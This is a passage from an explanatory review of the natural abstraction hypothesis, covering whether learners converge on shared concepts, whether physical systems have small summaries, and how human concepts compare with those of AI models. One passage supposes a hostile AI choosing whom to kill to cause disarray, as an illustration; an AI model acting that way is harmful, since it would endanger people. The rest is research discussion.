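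Someone else objected that an AI with completely foreign concepts could not understand our science books, so it would have to rediscover science through slow experiments, which might take decades. If it could understand the books, it could probably also understand what we want. The quantum-field AI avoids the slow experiments only because the thought experiment gives it complete physics and unlimited computation from the start.

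Writing out the exact quantum state of n particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, even if each particle has only two possible states. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer wouldn't need to write out these numbers, but it would need roughly as many parts as the system it was simulating. Participants in the thread accepted that the computation was intractable and treated the example as a worst case.

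The example contradicts only one of the three claims, convergence. Its world still has small summaries and people still think in them, but one very capable learner does not. That learner is like the one that stores all 100 readings from the gear and never calculates the average. Wentworth expects convergence because other correct ways of reasoning take too many resources, so an example with no limit on resources can't show whether real learners will converge.

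### AIs that agree with one another but not with us

Another commenter on Wentworth's post expects powerful AIs to understand people perfectly well, and to model the world in much the same way as one another, but not in our way. The commenter argues that the human ontology leads to some prediction error and that a powerful AI will aim for much less. In the commenter's view, every ontology with low enough error is very different from ours, whether it is fairly simple or very complex.

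The commenter calls this the "strong negation" of the natural abstraction hypothesis. An ordinary negation would be that a fair number of AIs won't share our ontology, while the strong negation is that almost no powerful AI will. Someone who holds the strong negation accepts convergence among powerful AIs but denies human-compatibility, as in the earlier example where every flood-forecasting program tracks the river's level while people watch an eddy under the bridge. If the better ontologies are very complex, abstractability is also in doubt. Evidence that AI models agree with one another doesn't refute the strong negation, which predicts such agreement.

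The commenter compares us to a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because it has evil people in it, and that replacing them with good people would fix it. An adult can follow this reasoning and predict what the child will say next, but would not use it to reform a government. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the strong negation, though, because the adult no longer simply divides people into good and evil but still thinks in terms of people and governments, as the child does.

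Better predictions can require different concepts. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a learner sorts its values into a fixed number of categories, then guesses each value from its category. With two categories, the best boundary is at 1/2, and the average squared error is 1/48. With three, the best boundaries are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the error falls to 1/108. The learner with three categories predicts better but has no boundary at 1/2. If it uses its own categories to work out whether a learner with two would call a value low or high, it will be wrong one time in six.

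A learner with 101 categories doesn't have this difficulty. Only the middle category straddles the old boundary, so the learner will be wrong about one time in 200. It can identify "low" almost perfectly, but only as a list of about 50 categories, not as a concept it uses. This is close to what the commenter expects of AI.

The result depends on the values being spread evenly. If they fell into two widely separated clumps, learners would keep a boundary in the gap no matter how many categories they added. The strong negation is therefore more plausible for human concepts that divide a continuum than for those that follow gaps in the world.

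### Would more computing power change the concepts?

One reason to expect foreign concepts is that ours may suit the limits of human brains. A researcher on LessWrong gave the example of a coin toss, which people treat as a matter of chance because they can't calculate the coin's flight. A machine that can calculate it doesn't need to treat the toss as a fifty-fifty chance. Suppose a coin turns over ten times before someone catches it. If the machine's measurement of the spin is off by 0.1 per cent, its estimate of the final angle will be off by 3.6 degrees, and it will call about one toss in 50 wrongly, rather than one in two.

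More computing power could also favour concepts at a higher level than ours. Some patterns may be visible only to a mind that can consider many things together. Another commenter said that people can hold about seven items in working memory, whereas a language model could take in a short book at once.

The usual reply is that finer modelling still takes far more computation and, for most purposes, improves predictions very little. A defender of the hypothesis on LessWrong imagined a hostile AI choosing whom to kill to cause the most disarray. It might model fine physical detail to aim its weapon, but it would choose the target by thinking about people and social groups. Engineers likewise still design cars using Newton's laws, because at motorway speed relativity changes the rate of a car's clock by only about five parts in a thousand trillion. On this view, a more powerful mind keeps the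 familiar concepts and adds finer ones.

The defender was replying to a worry that tiny improvements might add up when an AI combines many concepts in one calculation. He accepted that the hypothesis depends on these combined improvements not being worth the computation.

More computing power can't improve the forecast for a chaotic gas, because the precision of the instruments limits it. But a camera can measure a coin's spin well enough to predict how it will land. The argument from computing power is strongest for systems like the coin, where the detail is measurable and lasts long enough to matter but is too much for a person to process. Even there, the machine may still use its finer model to answer a question in our terms, such as whether the coin will land heads or tails.

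The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes a different argument, which does not depend on an AI thinking in fine detail. He expects a superintelligent AI to have options that no human could have thought of, and that our concepts fit awkwardly at best. Nobody can give a direct example, he points out, because any option that a person can describe is one that a person could think of. The closest substitute is an option that earlier people had not thought of. For most of history, the heart and the brain stopped within minutes of each other, and "dead" covered both. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped. Doctors had to decide whether such a patient was dead, and more detailed knowledge of the patient's body would not have settled the question.

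## Do physical systems have small summaries?

Abstractability, the claim that most physical systems have small summaries, is the only one of the three claims that isn't about learners. Physics gives good reason to expect most details of a system to matter less with distance, but it is much harder to show that the information that remains is small.

### How details fade

Frictionless billiard balls, each 6 centimetres across, sit in a row one metre apart. A player shoots the first ball along the row, but the aim is off by a billionth of a radian. After a metre the ball is a billionth of a metre to one side, so it hits the second ball slightly off centre, and the second ball leaves with an angular error about 17 times larger (1 metre divided by 6 centimetres). Each later collision multiplies the error by about 17 again. After seven collisions the error is about 20 degrees, and the moving ball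 misses the next one.

The total energy stays predictable, as it did for the gas in a sealed box. Chaos magnifies errors in predictions of nearly everything else, and noise from outside keeps adding new ones.

*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* argues that this kind of sensitivity is normal. Suppose a rule turns a million bits into one, and its output for each input was chosen by a coin toss. Someone who knows the rule and all but 50 of the input bits still has 2⁵⁰ inputs to consider, and almost exactly half of them give each output. The 999,950 known bits provide only about 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. Nearly all rules with a million input bits are like this. The laws of physics are not random rules, so we can't infer from this how many predictable quantities a real system has, but it does suggest that they are exceptions.

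The laws of mechanics preserve information even in a chaotic system, but they tend to make it useless, as a commenter on the LessWrong essay *A primer on chaos* pointed out. Someone who knows roughly where every ball starts has narrowed the possible states to a compact region. Over time, that region keeps its volume but stretches into ever finer threads that run through all the possible states, and nobody with ordinary instruments can use the information.

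A conserved quantity can be useless as a summary. A commenter on *Maybe Insensitive Functions* imagined a long row of coins in which a random but even number flip at each step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, but anyone who misses a single coin can't tell which it is. A good summary has to last, and observers also have to be able to work it out from only part of the system, as they can with the speed of a gear.

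### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's telephone theorem extends the argument from chaos to any long chain of interactions. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. His example is a toaster whose temperature someone measures from across the room, through many layers of air. Call the toaster's state M₀ and the layers M₁, M₂ and so on, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The theorem is that, in the limit of infinitely many layers, everything a layer reveals about the toaster is in some quantity that neighbouring layers share:

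fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

The idea of the proof in *The Telephone Theorem* takes four steps:

1. A layer can't contain more information about the toaster than the layer before it, so the amount of information never rises.
2. The amount can't fall below zero either, so it must level off.
3. Once it has nearly levelled off, each further step loses almost nothing, and neighbouring layers contain almost the same information about the toaster.
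4. If two layers contain exactly the same information, an observer of either one would assign the same odds to each possible state of the toaster. Those odds are the shared quantity f.

Suppose the message is yes or no, and each player passes it on correctly 99 per cent of the time. The hundredth player has the right answer only 57 per cent of the time, and the five-hundredth does about as well as guessing. But if the first player has a 1 per cent error rate and each later player has half the error rate of the one before, the answer is right 98 per cent of the time however long the line is.

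Information can also travel far when every copy has the same typical error. Wentworth describes cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, throwing the first away, and then doing the same with each new piece. If each cut has a typical error of 1 millimetre, a single chain of copies is off by about 4.5 millimetres after 20 rounds. Doubling produces about a million pieces after 20 rounds, and their average is typically within about 1 millimetre of the original length. The average also changes less with each round, so later rounds have nearly the same average even though no two pieces match exactly.

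One reader summarised the theorem, by his own account uncharitably, as two modest facts: to predict M₀ from a layer, it is enough to keep the odds that the layer gives for M₀, and a chain can't keep losing information forever. He found the mathematics close to tautological. He also noted that the theorem is about what to keep from a distant layer to work out one fixed starting point. An abstraction of a toaster should help predict many different things far away, which is harder. The odds in the theorem could also be very complicated, and nothing guarantees that they reduce to one familiar number like a temperature.

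### How many quantities survive

Wentworth once wrote that abstractability was "basically proven" if the proofs held up, but noted that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension. Chan and colleagues objected in 2023 that the claim is precisely about dimension. They agreed that the universe has good small summaries at large distances, but thought the evidence came from examples and intuition rather than the theorems. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. His intuitions from physics had led him to treat the existence of shared quantities as practically implying that there were few of them, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general.

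A system can fit the telephone theorem and still have no small summary. Suppose 1,000 identical balls move on a frictionless circular track so narrow that they can only collide head-on. When two of them collide elastically, they swap velocities. The collisions change which ball has which velocity, but the list of 1,000 velocities stays the same forever, so the summary has 1,000 numbers. On an ordinary billiard table, glancing collisions keep creating new velocities, and only a few totals, such as the energy, stay the same.

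Physicists call a system integrable if, like the balls on the track, it has as many independent conserved quantities as it has ways to move. Real systems can come close. In *Chaos not desk toy*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, the physicist David Weiss describes atoms that he and his colleagues confined to one dimension. The atoms kept their pattern of motion through thousands of collisions. Some of the forces on them broke the exact conservation laws, but so weakly that the atoms would take a very long time to reach equilibrium. Holding atoms in a line takes a carefully built experiment, so this is better evidence that large summaries are possible than that they are common.

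Even a chaotic system might not have a small summary. *Classical Fractons* (2025) studies particles whose laws of motion restrict how they can move. In the long run, the particles can move chaotically on a local scale while the system as a whole acquires new conserved quantities, which prevent it from reaching all the states its energy would allow. If the number of such quantities grew with the number of particles, the system's summary could be very long.

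### Simulations and models

The dimension therefore has to be measured. Wentworth made a first attempt in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), using a simulated network of 50,000 variables. He scattered them over a flat surface and linked neighbours, so that most pairs were many steps apart, as in physical space. Each variable was a weighted sum of the neighbours that fed into it, plus random noise. He then picked three small neighbourhoods at random and asked how many numbers were needed to summarise the information one held about another. The first two contained 109 and 129 variables.

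A standard matrix calculation answers this by finding the weighted sum of the variables in one neighbourhood that varies most closely with a weighted sum of those in the other, then the next such pair, and so on. Each pair's singular value measures how strongly its two sums vary together.

| Pair of weighted sums | Singular value, neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Singular value, neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
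| First | 599,000 | 750 billion |
| Second | 122 | 59 billion |
| Third | 0.19 | 250 million |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 2,200 |
| Fifth | 0.0002 | 15 |

Allowing for rounding errors, Wentworth concluded that seven or eight numbers were certainly enough in each case and that three were probably enough. Two of those three were nearly the same for every distant neighbourhood he compared, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging a neighbourhood added variables to its boundary but no numbers to its summary, so the summary was not simply a list of the boundary variables.

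The steep fall in the table is a little misleading, because a singular value depends on how much a quantity varies as well as on how well the neighbourhoods share it. If two neighbourhoods perfectly share one quantity with a variance of a million and another with a variance of 1, the singular values differ by a factor of a million, although a learner could predict either quantity exactly. The important figure is the number of values really above zero, and Wentworth had to judge which of the tiny ones were rounding errors.

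When Wentworth linked variables at random, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and matched less reliably. He had also chosen a link strength at the boundary between two regimes, which he expected to be the hardest case. With weaker links, noise erased everything over a distance, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominated the whole network.

The most serious limitation is that the network was linear, so it couldn't be chaotic. Wentworth had planned to handle chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update* explains why he dropped this plan. A chaotic system moves far from its starting point before returning arbitrarily close to it. A linear approximation covers only a small region around that point, so it misses the long path outside the region, which determines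 what information chaos erases.

A reader ran into a similar problem with a project Wentworth had suggested in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*. The project was to simulate some objects, calculate how much nudging each starting position would change each final position, and look for a few dominant patterns, which might correspond to the objects a person would recognise. The reader simulated hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. The calculated values exploded even for an arrangement that looked very stable on a large scale, so the method failed where anyone watching could see a simple summary. Wentworth suspected that microscopic chaos was the cause. Attempts to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life also basically didn't work, Wentworth later reported, although a local version of the calculation went well in a neural network that generates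 images.

Physicists have stronger results on a related question. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues studied diffusion and the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. They found that only a few combinations of each model's microscopic parameters govern its large-scale behaviour.

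Diffusion has a small summary. Suppose a particle hops once a second, by up to three places to the left or right, with a separate probability for each of the seven possible moves (including staying put). Its position after t seconds is the sum of t independent hops. The mean and variance grow in proportion to t, but the distribution's lopsidedness, in standard units, shrinks as 1/√t, and the excess weight in its tails shrinks as 1/t. After 10,000 seconds these are a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of what they were for a single hop. The seven probabilities then matter only through the average drift and the rate of spreading they produce.

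This is good evidence that very different microscopic laws can look alike at large scales. However, the evidence concerns the constants in the laws, whereas abstractability concerns the state of a particular system, such as where a drop of dye is now.

### How far away is far?

The telephone theorem applies at infinite distance, but most useful abstractions hold only over finite distances. Chan and colleagues pointed out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would drown it out before it reached another galaxy, and nothing about the gear will matter by the heat death of the universe. They asked whether abstractions come in clearly separate levels or blend into one another. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to cover finite distances, and said this had turned out harder than he expected.

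Part of the theorem carries over. If the first layer of air holds 10 bits of information about the toaster, the next 1,000 steps can't lose more than 10 bits in total, so at most 100 of them can lose a tenth of a bit or more. Most neighbouring layers must therefore carry nearly the same information about the toaster. But that might be only because the information disappeared in the first few steps.

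A thin tube of water with some dye in it shows how a summary can shrink over time. Any pattern of dye along the tube is a sum of waves, numbered from the longest to the shortest, on top of the average concentration. Diffusion multiplies the height of wave n by

e^(−n²t/τ),

where t is the time and τ depends on the length of the tube and how fast the dye spreads. For a sealed 10-centimetre tube and a typical small molecule, τ is about 12 days. Suppose all the waves start at the same height and an observer can detect a wave until it falls below 1 per cent of that height. After three hours, the observer needs 21 numbers to describe the remaining pattern. After 12 days two are enough, and after two months the waves have gone and only the total amount of dye is left.

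The answer to the question about levels therefore depends on how much time has passed, even though the tube itself hasn't changed. Around the three-hour mark, waves 21 and 20 disappear within about 20 minutes of each other, so the list has no natural stopping point and the summary is fairly large. But wave 2 fades after about two weeks and wave 1 lasts for nearly eight, so for almost six weeks the total and a single wave give an excellent small summary.

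### Rotating two particles

The size of a summary might also depend on how we describe the system. Chan and colleagues consider two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so the position of one gives information about the position of the other. We could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and separation, and then the shared information disappears. For instance, if the two positions are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, they share 0.74 bits of information, but the centre of mass and separation are independent. Physicists use both descriptions, and it isn't obvious which is right.

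Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. Each variable should describe one patch of space and time. Blending distant patches makes no sense, because an evolving creature's senses would not normally blend them either. Within a patch, people can use any description they like. One of the review's authors was not convinced, because describing a large collection of particles by its centre of mass seems perfectly reasonable, and a series of small, overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that mixes everything.

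Locality seems a good enough answer for the gear, whose patches stay in place and can be measured separately, but it doesn't settle the question for two particles side by side. The rotation is less of a problem for definitions based on information at a distance than for those based on redundancy. The two particles carry the same information about a distant third object whether they are described by their individual positions or by their centre of mass and separation, because each description can be converted into the other. A change of variables can alter the summary only if it mixes the system with the distant things one wants to predict.

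### Systems that keep their details

Wentworth gave an example of a very large summary: the DNA sequence of a tree. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, much of its sequence would carry little information about anything far away. But in a world with many related trees, the sequence of one helps to predict the others, however far away they are. A Norway spruce has about 20 billion letters of DNA, which take up about 5 gigabytes. Copying is also accurate (in people, about one letter in a hundred million changes per generation), so DNA comes close to the near-perfect transmission that the telephone theorem requires.

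Whether this counts against abstractability depends on what "small" means. Wentworth's wording requires only that a summary be much smaller than the system. A tree's DNA sequence meets that requirement, since a large tree contains more than 10²⁸ atoms and a full description of it would be far longer than the sequence. But no one could hold the sequence in mind. Wentworth answers that we can still refer to it, reason about it and discover new facts about it, as people did when they looked at wood under a microscope and found cells.

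Whether a system has a small summary also depends on the questions one wants to answer. In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a given set of queries about a system. A short stretch of DNA may be enough to identify a tree's species, but predicting all the proteins its descendants will make requires far more of the sequence.

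Engineers build systems that keep even more detail. A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* observed that designers often keep noise low and remove redundancy. A 10-terabyte hard drive holds 80 trillion bits that a computer can still read years later, and any of them could matter to someone on the other side of the world.

Societies may be the hardest case. Wentworth argues that across the sciences a handful of variables is enough for reliable predictions, as with the speed of a sled, but a reader of his 2021 post called the social sciences a notable exception. Societies are hard to summarize because people write things down, copy them and act on them, so the exact wording of a treaty or a scripture can affect events centuries later and thousands of miles away. Nobody in the debate has measured how many such details a society preserves. Unpredictability alone would not make societies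 an exception, because if noise erased everything about a society's present state within a century, an empty summary would be complete for predictions a century ahead.

Abstractability is a claim about "most physical systems", but no one has specified how to count them. By mass, most ordinary matter in the universe is thin gas and plasma, where the argument from noise and chaos is strongest. Trees, hard drives and governments are a negligible fraction of ordinary matter but a large share of what people think about.

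## Do human concepts match the summaries the world offers?

Researchers could test human-compatibility directly in a forest. They would scan the trees with instruments not tuned to human interests, calculate what information each part of the forest carries about distant parts, and fix the resulting summary before anyone had labelled anything. People would then walk through the same forest and name what they saw. The researchers would measure how much uncertainty remained about people's words given the summary, and about the summary given the words, so nobody would have to judge whether the summary looked "recognisable".

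No one appears to have run this test on a realistic system. Wentworth's simulated network had a small summary, but people have no words for the parts of a random network. The nearest attempt is in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, where Wentworth and Lorell ran a standard clustering algorithm twice, from different starting points, on four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. But this compares the algorithm with itself, not with botanists' species names. Even a match with those names would be a partial test, because a botanist chose the measurements.

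The evidence on human-compatibility is therefore indirect. It comes from how people learn words, how languages divide up colours, and how people and AI models sort the same things.

### Learning a word from a few examples

On AXRP, Wentworth pointed out that a baby who sees an apple and hears "apple" once or twice has more or less learned the word. He and Lorell show how surprising this is by counting the possible concepts. If the baby sees a million-bit image, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A concept sorts each one into apple or not apple, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible concepts.

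A yes-or-no example can at best halve the list of candidate meanings, so n examples can separate at most 2ⁿ of them. Three examples can single out one meaning from eight, and 20 can single out one from about a million. To pick one from the full list, a child would need 2^1,000,000 examples, a number with about 300,000 digits. So the child must start with a much shorter list.

A real example can give more information than a yes or a no, because an adult who holds up an apple has chosen it over everything else in the room. But even on the very generous assumption that all million bits of the image helped to show what the adult meant, one example could separate only about 2^1,000,000 candidates, a tiny fraction of the full list. The conclusion still holds, although the shortlist could be far longer than eight.

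The shortlist also doesn't need to rule out other meanings completely. A child who considered every meaning possible, but gave most of them almost no weight, would learn just as quickly. A meaning that starts with one chance in 1,000 takes the equivalent of about ten perfectly informative yes-or-no answers to establish. So the argument supports a strong preference for some meanings over others, which is a weaker claim than Wentworth's idea of a discrete set.

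Children learn a word from one or two examples only in clear cases. *Easy Words* (Gleitman and Trueswell, 2018) describes a first stage in which children pair words with what they see, slowly and with some mistakes. Learning becomes rapid and nearly free of errors only later, when children can use grammar as a clue. Adults who watch videos of parents talking to children and try to guess a word from the scene alone are right about 25 per cent of the time for nouns and less than 10 per cent for verbs, though most of them succeed on a few unusually clear scenes. These adults already have the concepts, so their difficulty is in working out which one the parent means.

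### Where the shortlist comes from

Wentworth proposes that the shortlist consists of natural abstractions. A rival explanation is that people are born with the same biases, which rule out the same meanings whether or not those meanings summarise anything. Either would explain how babies can understand adults. Researchers can start to distinguish between the two explanations by training learners that lack the biases.

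Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, did this with about 500 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. They extracted 1.77 million frames, paired them with 266,000 utterances, and trained separate neural networks on each child's recordings. The networks learned to match frames with the words spoken at the time, without special assumptions about how words work. Given a word such as "ball", a network then had to choose the right frame out of four. Across 41 categories, the best networks were right 51, 49 and 43 per cent of the time for the three children, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In the recordings that produced the lowest score, the parents were often discussing things the camera couldn't see.

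A general learning method can therefore pick up common nouns from a child's experience without built-in biases about words. The scores are modest, but some of the pictures are hard to classify. On an earlier test with 22 categories, a network trained on one child's recordings scored 63 per cent, and a much larger commercial model scored only 67. The more serious limitation is that the networks were trained on many uses of each word, so they did not do what the baby does with the apple.

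*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* comes closer to the baby's task. A network that had already learned to recognise many kinds of object could tell coatis from numbats after one or a few pictures of each. An untrained network and a classifier that worked directly on the pixels both did poorly. Experience can therefore supply a useful shortlist. But this network had learned from pictures sorted into human categories, so the shortlist may have come from the people who did the sorting.

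Some of the biases could be learned. Children tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape, and *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that simple networks can acquire biases from examples. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) explored when human-like biases emerge in an agent that starts with no meaningful knowledge and learns to follow one-word instructions in a simulated world. But learning doesn't always produce the human bias. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong essay, notes that some image classifiers rely more on texture, while people rely on shape.

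Inborn biases could be consistent with Wentworth's explanation, because evolution may have favoured babies whose guesses matched useful groupings. The biases would count against it only if they helped people agree with one another without helping them predict anything else, and none of these experiments tests whether that is the case.

### How far people agree with one another

Wentworth accepts that some human concepts don't match the natural boundaries. On the AXRP podcast, he said the telltale sign would be people getting confused whenever they used the word for such a concept with each other. But people may attach different concepts to the same word without noticing.

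Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either animals or politicians, for example by judging whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't guessing. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimated that samples of about 100 people contained 5 to 13 versions of the concept of each animal and 9 to 19 of each politician. The chance that two people chosen at random shared a version was 14 to 70 per cent, depending on the animal, and 13 to 33 per cent, depending on the politician.

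Participants mostly expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did. Smooth conversation is therefore poor evidence that people share a concept. *Avoiding Conflict* likewise argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing the same concepts.

Still, two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin can point to the same birds when asked for finches. In a second experiment, most of Marti and colleagues' participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided on whether seals are graceful. The features they agreed on are the ones that would help someone recognise a seal.

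People could also be weighing several natural groupings differently. Wentworth made this point about whales, which the Bible seems to class as fish and biologists class as mammals. A whale resembles a fish in body shape and a mammal in its genes and metabolism, so he places it at the edge of both clusters. Someone interested in swimming and someone interested in ancestry could then classify whales differently without either having an unnatural concept. But if each person's idea of a whale is a private blend of the two groupings, the blends could vary continuously, and Wentworth's version of discreteness would hold for the groupings but not for the concepts people use.

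Differences between languages raise the same problem. *Centroid analysis* describes a study of 1,010 concepts in 41 languages, which found that meanings vary between languages with little geographical, historical or cultural proximity. Ways of navigating differ too. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, imagine a third island off to one side of their route and follow its position against the stars as they travel. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it might not exist. But the imagined island and a modern chart both show how far the boat has come, so a navigator could in principle work out one from the other. The two systems look more like different forms of the same summary than rival summaries.

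### Colour names as compression

Colour provides the most precise evidence, because it varies continuously and a language could draw its boundaries anywhere. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, analysed 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, along with American English. Speakers of each had named 330 coloured chips. The researchers imagined a speaker who sees a chip and says a word, and a listener who tries to work out the colour. A larger vocabulary can tell the listener more but is more complex. The best vocabulary minimises

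I(M; W) − β I(Y; W),

where I(M; W) is the information that the word W carries about the speaker's meaning M, and I(Y; W) is the information it gives the listener about the colour Y. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth. If β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary calls every chip by the same word, and as β grows without limit, every chip gets a word of its own. In between, new categories appear at particular values of β, so a smooth change in the trade-off produces jumps in the vocabulary.

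Real languages came close to the optimum. Their average deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The average difference between each language and the artificial vocabulary with the best-fitting β was also 0.18, on a scale where 0 means identical, against 0.47 for the rival theory. The researchers tested both theories on languages they had left out when estimating how often speakers need to mention each colour. One adjustable number per language, β, therefore accounts for much of the variation in how people name colours.

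This shows that colour words compress human vision well, but not that they compress the light itself, because the researchers arranged the chips by how different they look to people. The human eye reduces the whole spectrum of light reflected from a chip to three numbers, and a creature with other receptors would start from a different arrangement. The listener also only has to identify the chip, not predict anything further away, such as whether a fruit will taste sweet.

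Researchers later tested whether human-like colour naming requires human biology. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, had networks play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but only when they had to communicate in separate symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that networks reached human-like systems most clearly when they both communicated and passed their language on to new learners.

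Other learners can arrive at efficient naming, but that doesn't show where the boundaries between colours come from. The agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, for instance, start from the same human colour space that Zaslavsky and colleagues used. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) attributes the patterns that languages share to a bias in human perception, which cultural transmission then magnifies. On that account, colour names are an example of learners agreeing because they perceive colour in similar ways.

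People can also leave much of the colour space unnamed. Speakers of Hadzane, the language of the Hadza people of Tanzania, named only about half of 23 coloured tiles on average, according to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*. Each tile received about eight different names across speakers. Yet when a speaker gave several tiles the same name, those tiles all fell within a single colour category known from other languages 74 per cent of the time.

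*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the compression account to artefacts and animals, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists further applications to grammatical person, tense and words like "this" and "that". These domains lack a ready-made map like the one for colour. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies the method to family terms, but notes that it is unclear how to measure the cognitive limits that would make one relative hard to distinguish from another. The optimum depends on those limits, so a poor estimate could make an ordinary vocabulary look more or less efficient than it is.

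### Comparing people with AI models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human judgements from 1970s experiments on how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The researchers grouped nearby items and compared the groups with the human categories. The models scored about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler systems that learn from which words occur together, did about as well. The categories must be easy to learn from text, which is unsurprising because the people who wrote the text were using them.

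The models did worse at reproducing differences within a category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" was closer than "penguin" to "bird" on the map. For most models, the correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.2. This may understate how well the models capture typicality, because a model could represent it in some way other than the distance between two words.

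The paper also concludes that models compress information more efficiently than people, who give up efficiency for richer meaning. The method can't support this, because its score combines the complexity of a grouping with the spread of each group on the model's own map, and the algorithm that formed the models' groups minimises that spread. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 2, 8 and 10 on a line. The algorithm pairs 0 with 2 and 8 with 10, which puts every item 1 unit from the centre of its group, for an average squared distance of 1. A person who pairs 0 with 8 and 2 with 10 scores 16, although the two groupings are equally complex. The result could easily be reversed on a map based on the person's judgements.

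Comparisons of how people and vision networks judge the similarity of pictures are more informative, because they also show what affects the match. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a network's training data and objective affected how well it matched human judgements much more than its architecture, which had essentially no effect. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. The finding about architecture counts against the view that agreement comes from similar designs, while the importance of training data supports critics who think models resemble us because we choose what they see.

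Muttenthaler and colleagues also improved the match with a simple linear adjustment. They fitted it to human judgements from one dataset, and it substantially improved agreement on two others. The networks must already have contained much of the information people used, but weighted it differently.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) examined those weights by breaking the similarity judgements into separate dimensions. People could make sense of many of the networks' dimensions. But people relied mainly on what things are, while the networks relied mainly on how they look. Even the dimensions that seemed to match did so only approximately.

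Brains and networks can also separate the same concepts in different ways. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) used brain scans to study how well different areas distinguish concepts. The areas that distinguished them best kept the centres of the concepts further apart. In most layers of artificial networks, better performance came from spreading each concept over more dimensions. This difference matters little for the claim that people and machines draw on the same information, but it matters a lot for anyone hoping to read a network by looking for brain-like patterns.

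### Trees, money and justice

A calculation that starts from the world can recover a human concept only if the concept depends mainly on the thing it describes. A tree's roots, trunk and leaves occur together whether or not anyone names them, so a logger and a program trained on laser scans could both learn to infer one from another. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* contrasted trees with justice, which may depend on social instincts that evolved through a long series of accidents. They allowed that game theory might supply some natural concepts related to justice. Any group that cooperates has to deal with cheats, for example, but many details of justice still depend on instinct and custom.

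Some of those details vary. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka traced how "fair" came to refer to proper procedure in English, and *The Human Visual System Can Inspire New Interaction Paradigms for LLMs* (2025) reports her finding that other languages lack the word and its implications. Models also seem to match people less well on subjective concepts. In *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024), language models asked which colours go with which words did relatively poorly on emotions and on impressions such as "old fashioned". Despite both results, these concepts may summarise something in the world, since the models may have had too little relevant data.

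Wentworth's quick check for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually grasp it from a few examples without a formal definition. "Money" passes easily. But a concept that reflected only a habit of thought all people happened to share would also pass, so passing doesn't show whether a concept comes from the world or from us.

Money also shows why the two can be hard to separate. A banknote's value depends on other people accepting it, so someone who examined only the paper and ink would never discover what it was worth. But someone who watched a few shops would soon need the concept of money to predict what customers could take home. Once people act on a concept, their behaviour becomes part of the world that other learners have to predict.

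A sufficiently powerful institution can have the same effect by decree. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit. Anyone who wanted to predict the duty on imported tomatoes then had to use the court's classification. That classification also became redundant in Wentworth's sense, because a customs manual, an invoice or an official's behaviour could each reveal it. Wentworth agrees that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural when influential agents use it.

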